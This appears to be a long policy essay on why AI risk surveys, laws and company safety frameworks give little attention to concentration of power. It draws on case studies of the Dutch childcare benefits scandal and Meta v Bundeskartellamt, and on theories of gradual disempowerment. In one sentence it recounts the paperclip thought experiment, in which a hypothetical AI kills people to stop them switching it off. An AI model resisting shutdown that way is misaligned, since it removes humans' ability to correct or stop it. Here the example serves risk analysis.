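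The experts rated only those of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that nobody would take new measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and again assuming that governments and companies would take cost-effective ones.

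| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

These were the five most severe risks under business as usual, and they differed very little in severity. The experts expected cost-effective measures to more than halve the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics, but to help less with power centralization. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

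The 18.0% figure is much less precise than it looks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, which reflects only variation between experts. People who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. The heading also includes the "unfair distribution of benefits", so some experts may have been thinking mainly about inequality.

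Other features of the survey could have made power seem less serious. The researchers acknowledge that a security disaster may be easier to place on the severity scale than a gradual social change. The scale also ranks permanent authoritarian rule with a million deaths, though the researchers note that 100 million might be a closer equivalent.

A simpler question avoids some of these problems. The researchers asked every expert to pick the three risks from the whole list that most concerned them. Of these experts, 23.5% picked power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. The list's separate categories did not stop them from noticing power, probably because power had its own heading. The fault-tree experiments would predict this, but they also suggest that the heading may have made the risk seem larger.

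### Eighteen risks at 10%

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The researchers warn against concluding from this that at least one catastrophe is very likely, because they did not ask about the chance of various combinations of catastrophes and because the catastrophes are probably correlated.

Suppose each of the 18 risks has exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance that none does is 0.9¹⁸, or 15%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 85%. If all 18 always happen together, the chance of at least one is only 10%. The expected number of catastrophes is 1.8 in both cases, but in the second there is a 10% chance of 18 at once and a 90% chance of none.

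A government would need to prepare differently for these two situations. In the first, it should expect one or two disasters of different kinds and will need specialists in all of them. In the second, it will probably see no disaster, but finding and removing the common cause would be worth far more than any specialist's work. The experts' ratings fit either situation and anything in between.

Some of the 18 categories overlap. The researchers mention that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Two groups of experts could therefore have given a 10% chance to partly the same event. They list this overlap as a limitation of the study, noting that disinformation and the loss of trust in institutions are linked but that their taxonomy "forced distinct labels".

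### What laws and policies address

The MIT AI Risk Initiative worked with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, to find out which risks policymakers address. CSET maintains AGORA, an archive of laws, standards and other documents about AI. In the latest round, announced in April in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), the team used a language model to rate more than 1,000 documents on how well they covered each of the repository's 24 subdomains.

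The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the most documents covered security vulnerabilities, governance failure, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency. The fewest covered AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm.

None of the five risks that the Delphi experts rated most severe is among the five that policymakers cover most. The mismatch therefore extends well beyond power, although power is the only one of the five most severe risks in the least-covered group. Environmental harm is also in that group, and the experts gave it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe even with cost-effective measures.

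Most of the documents behind the ranking are American, in English and from the federal government, and many are proposals that never became law. The machine ratings are only roughly reliable. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot in which the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents before choosing Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. A proper validation study was still under way when the team released the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses the archive as of 23 March 2026.

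The model is known to tend to count a document as covering a risk whenever the text contains governance language. An older page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warns that the model misapplied "governance failure" so badly that nobody should rely on its high ranking. Such errors overstate coverage, so they are unlikely to explain why power ranks so low. But the model could also have understated coverage of power by missing passages that describe it in other terms, such as "market dominance".

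A bigger problem is that AGORA collects documents that deal directly with AI, so it largely leaves out general competition, labour and election law. An AI company that wants to buy its main rival may need a competition authority's permission even if no AI policy mentions power. The map is therefore good evidence that few American AI policies address power centralization, but weak evidence that the law as a whole neglects it.

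The pattern extends beyond the United States. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of the African Union and 13 countries. Those that mentioned risks mostly discussed disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Concentrated power, democratic erosion and dependence on foreign technology received little attention, though Kenya's strategy did discuss the power of platforms. Iluobe and Selvan coded every document by hand, so machine-rating errors cannot explain the result. However, their sample is small and includes only occasions on which AI was the main subject.

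### Scoring the best-known instruments

Counting documents gives a minor bill the same weight as the EU AI Act. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead scores 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies on 29 types of risk. A score of 0 means the document does not mention the risk, 1 that it mentions the risk without requiring anything, 2 that it contains specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 that it backs these with enforcement, such as audits or penalties.

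The average of all 609 scores was 0.64. Franklin also grouped the risks into eight categories, five of which appear below.

| Category of risk | Average of 21 instruments | Anthropic's policy | Google DeepMind's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Governance and institutional | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
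| Economic and systemic | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Alignment and control had the highest coverage score and economic and systemic risks the lowest, but even the highest was barely above the score for a mention. Macroprudential regulation of AI, the equivalent of what bank supervisors introduced after 2008, was among 11 topics with almost no coverage anywhere. Franklin worries that the companies' high scores on technical safety give a false impression that they have covered risks in general.

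Low averages are less alarming than they look because specialised rules score badly outside their own category. If eight laws each scored 3 in a different category, for perfect coverage with full enforcement, and 0 in the other seven, every category would have an excellent law, but the average score would be 3 ÷ 8, or 0.375, which is lower than Franklin's 0.64. The highest score that any binding instrument achieves in a category is a better measure of a gap. There is still a problem by that measure, since only 2% of category-level scores were 3s, almost all of them for the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act.

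The categories also do not cleanly separate power from other issues. Franklin puts the concentration of AI laboratories and their influence over regulators under "governance and institutional", which had the second-highest average, so the 0.30 for economic and systemic risks is not a score for power. The scores are also one person's judgements, although Franklin published the reasoning and invited corrections.

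### What companies monitor

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that nine monitored only two to four areas of danger. The usual ones are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over an AI system. None of the twelve had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and most did not explain why they had left a risk out.

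OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A monopoly that grows over several years would have trouble meeting them. It is not instantaneous, and a company that tests only its own models would find it hard to measure. It might be impossible to remedy, but by the time anyone could be sure of that, a warning would be of little use. The evaluators note that neither company explained how the risks it excluded had failed the criteria.

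Google DeepMind's researchers have been more explicit about why they left out structural risks. In their April 2025 safety paper, Shah and colleagues pointed out that these risks often call for new institutions, and described them as "a much bigger category" in which each risk often needs its own approach. The paper grouped risks by the kind of remedy so that a team could work on similar solutions together, and such varied risks did not suit that grouping.

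Shah and colleagues add that their technical work could still help, because if developers learn to train models to follow almost any specification, regulators will be able to impose rules too vague to write as code. This division of labour is reasonable as long as somebody takes on the other half, but the documents in AGORA suggest that few AI policymakers have.

Legislation may give company policies more force without making them broader. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A company could be fined for failing to run cyberattack tests promised in its framework, but these fines would not apply to its market position unless the framework included commitments about that too.

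### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. The code's safety chapter applies only to companies whose models pose systemic risk as the Act narrowly defines it.

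These companies must identify systemic risks in two ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares the Code with company policies. They must always assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to look for others. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch responsible AI organisation ALLAI, summarises the broad types they should consider as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society.

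The Code gives concentration of power as an example of what this wider search might find. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that the AI evaluation organisation METR based largely on the Code, also gives it as an example, along with economic security, but then concentrates on four key risks. A real company could easily do the same, because the Code requires it to consider whether its model might concentrate power but allows it to conclude that there is no systemic risk of this kind.

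The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* has a company identify the risks from its model, analyse each one, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not. A company that does not identify concentration of power as a risk in the first step will not analyse it in the second. The company reports its process to the Commission's AI Office, so an official could object, but the company makes the initial judgement, even though the risk may be the company's own success.

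The International AI Safety Report has changed in a similar direction. Its first full edition, in January 2025, divided systemic risks into six headings: the labour market, the global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, and copyright. The 2026 edition has two, labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy. The market concentration heading, which was the closest to power concentration, is gone, and the new heading on human autonomy covers part of what human disempowerment would involve. This edition concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the change probably reflects a narrower scope rather than a finding that markets had become less concentrated. But policymakers who use the headings as a checklist will no longer find one for market concentration.

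### Why power gets so little coverage

Limited legal authority explains much of what the Code leaves out, at least in Europe. The Code can only help companies meet duties already in the AI Act, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter mentioned "challenging legal constraints" and assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They also asked the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities. A firm that used low prices and long contracts to become a hospital's only possible supplier would gain power even if its model had no unusual capability. By this reasoning, competition law should deal with that firm. The Delphi study also concludes that competition policy and labour protections suit such problems better than technical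 safeguards do.

Difficulty of measurement does not fully explain why frameworks leave some risks out. The Delphi experts disagreed most about risks with no historical record, including power centralization, misalignment and dangerous capabilities, yet the leading companies cover the last two in detail. This is probably because a company can test its own model for dangerous capabilities in a laboratory, but needs data from customers and competitors to measure dependence. Franklin makes a related point, that policymakers cover the risks existing institutions know how to handle. Job losses, for example, are measurable but would need a coordinated response from labour ministries, schools and welfare systems.

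Companies also have an obvious interest in leaving their own market power out of their safety policies. Franklin argues that they write well about risks when controlling those risks helps them keep selling AI, and neglect risks they contribute to. The scores only partly support this. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored above average on the category that contains laboratory concentration, though they may have earned those points on other risks in it. The fact that companies write their own policies also can't explain why American lawmakers and African governments say little about power. Lobbying might explain it, and Iluobe and Selvan cite research that large technology firms influence which issues governments prioritize. They also give the simpler explanation that governments short of money for health and electricity see AI mainly as a chance to catch up.

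The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that some subdomains may have low coverage because lawmakers have only recently begun to think about AI. This explanation is convincing for AI welfare and risks from interacting AI systems, but much less so for power and the environment, since governments had laws against monopolies and pollution long before they had AI policies. If AI's novelty were the main cause, coverage of power should also rise as the field matures, but the International AI Safety Report has dropped its heading on market concentration.

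Together, these explanations could account for most of the low coverage, and none of them involves silos. The mapping shows only that policymakers have written little under the category for power, not that evidence about power is scattered across other categories. Adding the category to more documents would not help much if the people responsible for those documents lack the legal authority or the data to act.

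Silos are a better explanation for gaps between institutions. For example, a gap could open between the EU's AI rules, which focus on what models can do, and competition authorities, which generally wait for a merger or a complaint. When the chairs of the EU safety chapter finished their work in July 2025, they complained that the AI Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow frontier developments and work out what they meant for the Office. They proposed a foresight unit with strong technical expertise. This unit would notice a new capability sooner, but would notice a hospital's growing dependence on one supplier only if its remit also included markets.

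## Three cases read category by category and as a whole

Some institutions have combined findings from separate fields. The argument about siloed categories largely depends on the premise that nobody does this, and three cases offer a rough test of that premise. They concern Dutch parents on childcare benefit, Facebook's users in Germany, and people who use AI chat assistants.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

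The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for more than half a million households. It normally pays within eight weeks, before checking the claim, and later takes back any money it thinks parents were not entitled to. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) describes in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020) how this political choice left the system open to abuse. From 2011, the benefits office, a division of the tax administration, focused increasingly on fraud. It went further after a gang registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

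From 2013 the office used a self-learning algorithm to estimate which applications were likely to contain errors. It drew on dozens of indicators, and staff checked the riskiest applications by hand. From at least March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch, and not being Dutch made a check more likely in combination with other indicators. A check could be ruinous because officials often demanded the whole benefit back over a small mistake. Some households had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

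Several bodies investigated the affair, each from its own angle. The national ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the office's approach was disproportionately harsh. An advisory committee found that the office had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and crossed them. Government auditors found that staff had used nationality in the risk model and in fraud investigations, and noted that the data protection authority would assess whether this was lawful.

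The authority found three violations. The office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities without needing them, had used nationality in the risk model, and had used it in searches for organised fraud. Twice in 2014, staff requested extra information about every applicant of one nationality, once for Ghanaians and once for Bulgarians. The authority judged both the risk model's use of nationality and the fraud searches to be discriminatory. Foreigners who live in the Netherlands lawfully can also claim the benefit, so the office could have used an indicator that treated Dutch citizens, registered EU citizens and holders of valid residence permits alike.

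In November 2021 the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million. Its decision, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), justifies the size of the fines partly on the grounds that parents were in a "highly dependent and unequal position" towards the state. Most could not afford childcare without the benefit, so they had no real chance to refuse to let the office process their data. This is close to a finding about power, but the privacy regulator used it only to justify a larger fine for misusing data. The regulator had no remit to decide whether parents should have to repay everything over a small mistake.

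A parliamentary committee examined the parts of the case together. It questioned ministers and officials in public, and in December 2020 it published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The committee blamed the benefits office, ministers, parliament itself for passing such rigid laws, and the administrative courts for upholding a harsh reading of those laws for years. The government resigned in January 2021. In 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more widely, again found failures in all three branches of the state.

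The combined reading explains why parents had so little power. They needed the money, so they could not refuse the checks, and had little hope of reversing a decision while the courts sided with the office. None of this depended on nationality. When the office removed nationality from the model in October 2018, it ended a breach of privacy law and a form of discrimination, but a Dutch parent with a mistake in the paperwork was no better off.

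The categories hid this to some extent. The authority examined only nationality and only childcare benefit, leaving out the office's three other benefits. It dealt separately with a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, for which it fined the tax office another €3.7 million in April 2022. The list held 270,000 people, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) notes that some of the benefits parents were on it.

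Treating the case as a privacy matter also revealed things that a general inquiry might have missed. After a tip-off in April 2017, the tax administration told the authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks. It corrected this statement only in April 2019. The authority could demand documents, interview staff and inspect computer systems, so it did not have to rely on the tax administration's word.

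Much of the delay had little to do with categories. The false answer added to it, and the trade magazine Computable reported that the first fines came a year late because the authority was short of staff. Like the warnings before the 2008 financial crisis, the ombudsman's criticism, public since 2017, gave people in a position to act enough information to start asking questions. The algorithm was also only part of the cause, since the state's power over parents came mainly from the law, the cost of childcare and political decisions about fraud.

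Redress is still under way. By the end of 2025 officials had assessed nearly all of the 69,000 or so applications, according to a progress letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. About 60% of recognised victims received the minimum of €30,000, according to answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house. The average was about €40,400 and the total over €1.7 billion. Some parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that it aimed to compensate everyone by the end of 2027, and rejected a suggestion that the scheme was repeating the old distrust and bureaucracy.

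The total is more than 600 times the first set of fines. Fines and compensation have different purposes, but anyone who judged the scandal by its privacy file alone would have badly underestimated it.

### Meta v Bundeskartellamt

The Dutch privacy regulator noticed the parents' dependence but could do little about it. Germany's competition authority used a privacy breach as evidence that a company had abused its market power.

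Anyone who joined Facebook had to accept terms that let its owner, Meta, collect data about them from Instagram, WhatsApp and unrelated websites and apps. Meta linked these data to people's Facebook accounts and automatically built detailed profiles for advertisers. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, prohibited Meta from doing this without users' separate consent, and from making that consent a condition of using Facebook. It found that Meta dominated the German market for social networks and had abused that position by imposing terms that conflicted with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

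Either kind of authority could have missed the problem on its own. A privacy regulator might have seen millions of people who had clicked "Sign up", and a competition authority looking for high prices would have found a free service. The problem is easier to see when consent and competition are examined together, because agreement means less when people have nowhere else to go, and a company that charges no money can still give its users a worse deal by demanding more data.

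Meta appealed, and the court in Düsseldorf doubted whether a competition authority could judge compliance with the GDPR, normally a task for privacy regulators. In July 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a competition authority could do so if the finding was necessary to establish an abuse.

The Court reasoned that the GDPR regulates cooperation among privacy authorities but does not forbid a competition authority from finding a breach. To decide whether a dominant company has abused its position, the authority must consider all the circumstances and ask whether the company departed from normal competition in a way that hinders competition. A breach of the GDPR may be "a vital clue". Companies now compete partly through their access to personal data, so ignoring privacy law would make competition law less effective. The competition authority would not be taking over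 the privacy regulator's job, because it would note the breach only to establish the abuse.

Conversely, a company's dominance is an important factor in deciding whether its users gave consent freely. Users of a dominant company can still give valid consent, but the company has to prove that they gave it freely. This comes from the final part of the ruling, which the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) reproduces on its page *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023).

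No EU law said how the two kinds of authority should work together. The Court therefore relied on the general duty of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties, from which it derived a procedure:

1. The competition authority checks whether a privacy regulator or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. It may not contradict such a ruling, but can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
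2. If the ruling's scope is unclear, if a privacy regulator is still investigating, or if none is and the competition authority suspects a breach, it must consult the regulator.
3. The regulator must reply within a reasonable time.
4. If the regulator does not reply or has no objection, the competition authority may continue.

The Bundeskartellamt had already done much of this. In October and November 2018 it contacted the federal, Hamburg and Irish privacy regulators. None was investigating similar facts, and none objected.

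The duty is fairly limited. It applies once a competition authority is examining a possible abuse, and it does not require privacy regulators to report signs of market power they come across. German law allows the authorities to exchange information, including trade secrets, but does not require them to do so regularly. In *The Meta Platform Case*, Parona (2024) calls administrative cooperation procedures the "missing steps".

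After long negotiations, Meta introduced settings that let people keep their Facebook data separate from their Instagram data and from data collected on other websites. It withdrew its appeal, and the case closed in October 2024. This made the decision final, although no court gave a final ruling on whether Meta had abused its position. The Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024) cautions that some competition concerns remain and that other authorities now have better tools. In particular, the EU's Digital Markets Act, which draws on the case, restricts how the largest platforms combine data across services without valid consent. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under that law for making users either pay or agree to have their data combined.

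Here the categories helped reveal the problem, because competition law raised the question of Meta's power and privacy law provided a standard for judging how Meta had used it. Users could now refuse one practice without leaving Facebook. But Meta kept its dominant position, and the case ended more than five years after the decision.

The approach could matter for AI, since the Bundeskartellamt's *Review of 2024* warns of new dependencies in a field where large technology companies are present at almost every stage, from data to language models. But competition law would not let the authority use this approach against a company that was not dominant, or against a state using its official powers over people claiming benefits.

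### Chat assistants

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) tries to give a combined reading of chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It rates how closely nine types of harm are associated with five types of AI system. Among the five types, "general AI" means machine learning and automated decision systems of all kinds. "Chatbots" are conversational interfaces built on any technology, including older rule-based ones. "LLM chatbots" are general-purpose assistants built on large language models (LLMs), and "task-specific AI" covers tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

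| Type of harm | General AI | LLMs | Chatbots | LLM chatbots | Task-specific AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of skills | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| False information | Partial | Strong | Little or none | Strong | Partial |
| Less agency and autonomy | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | Little or none |
| Relational and social harms | Little or none | Partial | Partial | Strong | Little or none |
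| New kinds of harm, such as deepfakes | Little or none | Strong | Little or none | Strong | Little or none |
| Economic and labour harms | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Power centralization and lock-in | Strong | Partial | Little or none | Strong | Partial |
| Environmental harms | Strong | Strong | Little or none | Strong | Partial |
| Lack of transparency and means to contest | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |

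A specialist who read only one row would have little reason to single out LLM chatbots, because for seven of the nine harms at least one other type of system also has a strong association. The pattern appears only in the columns, where LLM chatbots have nine strong associations and no other type has more than five.

Ghosh and colleagues propose a mechanism that links the harms. A chatbot usually gives one fluent answer, which seems authoritative, so people come to rely on it and check it less. Employers then expect staff to use it. Growing use attracts money and talent to chatbots and the data centres behind them, so alternatives become harder to find and people rely on chatbots even more. If this is right, the design of one product is a shared cause of harms that specialists in education, labour, energy and competition normally study separately.

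The table is weak evidence for this because it records the researchers' judgement rather than measurements. They use it to explain why they chose to study LLM chatbots. The appendix gives no rule for telling a strong association from a partial one, and doesn't indicate that anyone else rated the systems independently. The rows are mostly harms that the rest of the paper attributes to chatbots, so a full column for LLM chatbots is unsurprising. The ratings also don't show how common or severe each harm is, so nine strong associations are not necessarily worse than one.

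Some ratings are hard to reconcile. Ghosh and colleagues define general AI in a way that should include the systems that make deepfakes, yet they rate deepfakes as largely not applicable to it. Another team might well fill in the table differently.

The proposed common cause is also open to doubt as an explanation of power. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that task-specific tools built on the same concentrated computing power, data and labour would reproduce the harms of that concentration, whatever interface they used. If so, a company that replaced its chatbot with specialised tools could be just as powerful. Ownership of the computers and data would be the more important cause, though the chat format might help the owners attract users.

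Reading across so many fields can also make errors easier to miss. The paper states that data centres created a ninefold increase in American energy consumption in 2024, which is impossible because they use only a few per cent of the country's electricity. An energy specialist would probably have caught this. The broader argument does not depend on that figure, but anyone who combines findings from nine fields needs specialists to check them.

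Power has its own row, and much of the evidence came from specialised research, so the categories did not hide the possible shift in power here. The combined reading adds a hypothesis about how the harms reinforce one another. Ghosh and colleagues accept that chat helps some people, including some with disabilities, and that researchers still have to study the long-term effects.

### Did anyone combine the findings?

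Somebody read each of the three cases as a whole, though neither the Dutch parliament nor Ghosh and colleagues had a duty to. Parliament's first committee reported more than three years after the ombudsman's criticism.

The Bundeskartellamt is the clearest counterexample to the premise. It had a permanent duty to look for abuses of market power, and it acted against Meta's terms of use when the privacy regulators it consulted had no similar investigation open. It had staff, legal powers and, eventually, a court ruling that it could use privacy rules as evidence. This supports making somebody responsible for examining power and giving them access to other specialists' findings. The privacy rules were useful because they were a separate standard that the competition authority had not written.

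None of the cases shows that separation was the main obstacle. False information, a shortage of staff and a lack of political will held up the Dutch investigations, and years of litigation and negotiation held up the German one. Moving everyone into one department would not have solved those problems.

The cases are also a biased sample, because they include only shifts in power that somebody noticed by comparing separate records. Researchers could reduce this bias by randomly sampling automated systems from public registers, including systems that had caused no scandal. For each system, they could check whether anyone had compared the privacy, discrimination and complaints records and asked whether people could still refuse or appeal.

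## Theories in which many harms add up to a loss of human influence

The Dutch benefits office, Facebook and chat assistants each affect one part of people's lives. Two theories claim more broadly that many separate effects of AI could combine until people can no longer recover from a disaster or steer their own institutions. Kasirzadeh proposed the first, the accumulative hypothesis. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) proposed the second in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Both theories are about the future, so they rest mostly on reasoning, analogies and imagined scenarios.

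### Small disruptions and a final shock

Earlier writers on existential risk from AI usually imagined a single decisive event. In the best-known example, somebody tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system kills everyone because people might switch it off and their bodies contain material it can use.

Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to absorb a shock and recover. Eventually some event triggers a collapse that nobody can undo. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

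The hypothesis borrows four stages from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another:

1. **Perturbation.** Something small goes wrong, such as a bug in one AI model.
2. **Propagation.** The effects spread through connections, for instance because other systems use that model's output.
3. **Compounding.** The effects grow as one failure overloads other parts of the system or feeds back to where it began.
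4. **Catastrophic transition.** Past some threshold, a small extra disturbance changes the whole system abruptly, as a glass shatters under increasing pressure.

A decisive catastrophe could pass through the same stages, but one superintelligent system would start it and quickly affect almost every part of society. In an accumulative catastrophe, many different AI systems each disrupt a few sectors, and the disruptions amplify one another where they overlap.

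Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a 2040 scenario called MISTER, which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In it, personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hijacked smart fridges to attack power grids, and small laboratories design pathogens with AI. Both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves, and AI systems unfairly single out some people for scrutiny. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.

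Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, and people riot. After years of deepfakes, they don't trust the officials who are trying to restore order. Governments are too busy with problems at home to work together, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The figures are invented, and the scenario is not a forecast. Its five components closely resemble headings in existing taxonomies, and a separate team working on each would have plenty of harm to report. But the teams might not notice that deepfakes erode the same trust that a government needs in a blackout.

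Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down a fragile society, but the trigger in the example, a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A shock that people had survived before AI weakened their institutions would illustrate the argument better.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies worldwide. The pandemic supports the claim that shocks spread quickly, but it is poor evidence that they are irreversible, since most of those economies recovered.

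Later papers apply the idea more narrowly. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) looks at how repeated interactions between people and AI may do harm through their order, persistence or feedback, even if no single event clearly breaks a rule. It calls its scenario illustrative. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that less widely shared prosperity, poorer learning and unequal access to AI could increase polarisation and eventually lead to catastrophe.

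*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "accumulative systemic risks" as a heading, with separate subheadings for the erosion of knowledge, power concentration, mass unemployment, the lock-in of values, and human enfeeblement. It warns that risks overlap and amplify one another. But separate teams could easily take one subheading each, which would turn a theory about links between categories into five more silos.

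### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues are less interested in disruption than in why the economy, culture and the state serve people at all. They use "alignment", a word that AI researchers usually apply to AI systems, for the degree to which any system gives people what they want. Their argument has six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as governments and economies, are fairly well aligned with human preferences, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
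2. People keep them aligned explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of alignment will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
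6. If they become misaligned together, people may be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end perhaps unable to survive.

Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because it has always been there. A café serves coffee because it needs customers with money, not out of kindness. Most of those customers earned their money by working, and the café also needs farmers, drivers and baristas to supply the coffee. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI did nearly all the work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

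States, too, have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to citizens because they need them less. The comparison is suggestive, though Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one while earning vast sums from it. Good institutions can therefore survive one kind of independence from taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens' work, so its example doesn't show that such institutions would survive the kind of independence that AI might bring.

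The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas spread through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers usually lost them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that create ideas and pass them to one another would weaken this limit, because an idea could spread even if it ruined everyone who believed it.

People could lose influence in this way without anyone planning it and without AI systems seeking power. A company that checks every decision by hand may lose business to one that doesn't. Young people may stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which would leave employers with little choice but to use AI. Governments may automate their armies and offices because they fear falling behind their rivals.

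### How one remedy can weaken another

The economy, culture and the state can keep one another in check, as when governments regulate companies or voters' values influence governments. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that such influence can work against people just as easily. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their wealth to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

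Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can buy what they need again, so the economy looks better aligned. But citizens now depend for money on a government that no longer depends on their taxes or needs their work, so they cannot threaten to stop working if it cuts their payments.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, takes this further in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. If a basic income were people's only income, many might feel forced to become full-time activists, because lobbying for larger payments would be the only way to get ahead. They might also have to compete for resources with digital beings that seemed more deserving. The second worry is much more speculative than the first.

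Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds a mechanism based on attention. Officials respond to visible crises, and each emergency takes money and staff from work on slower problems. Eventually, no one has the expertise to anticipate those problems or overrule an AI system. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. These figures depend on parameters Sahoo chose and are not forecasts.

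### Prosperity that masks the loss

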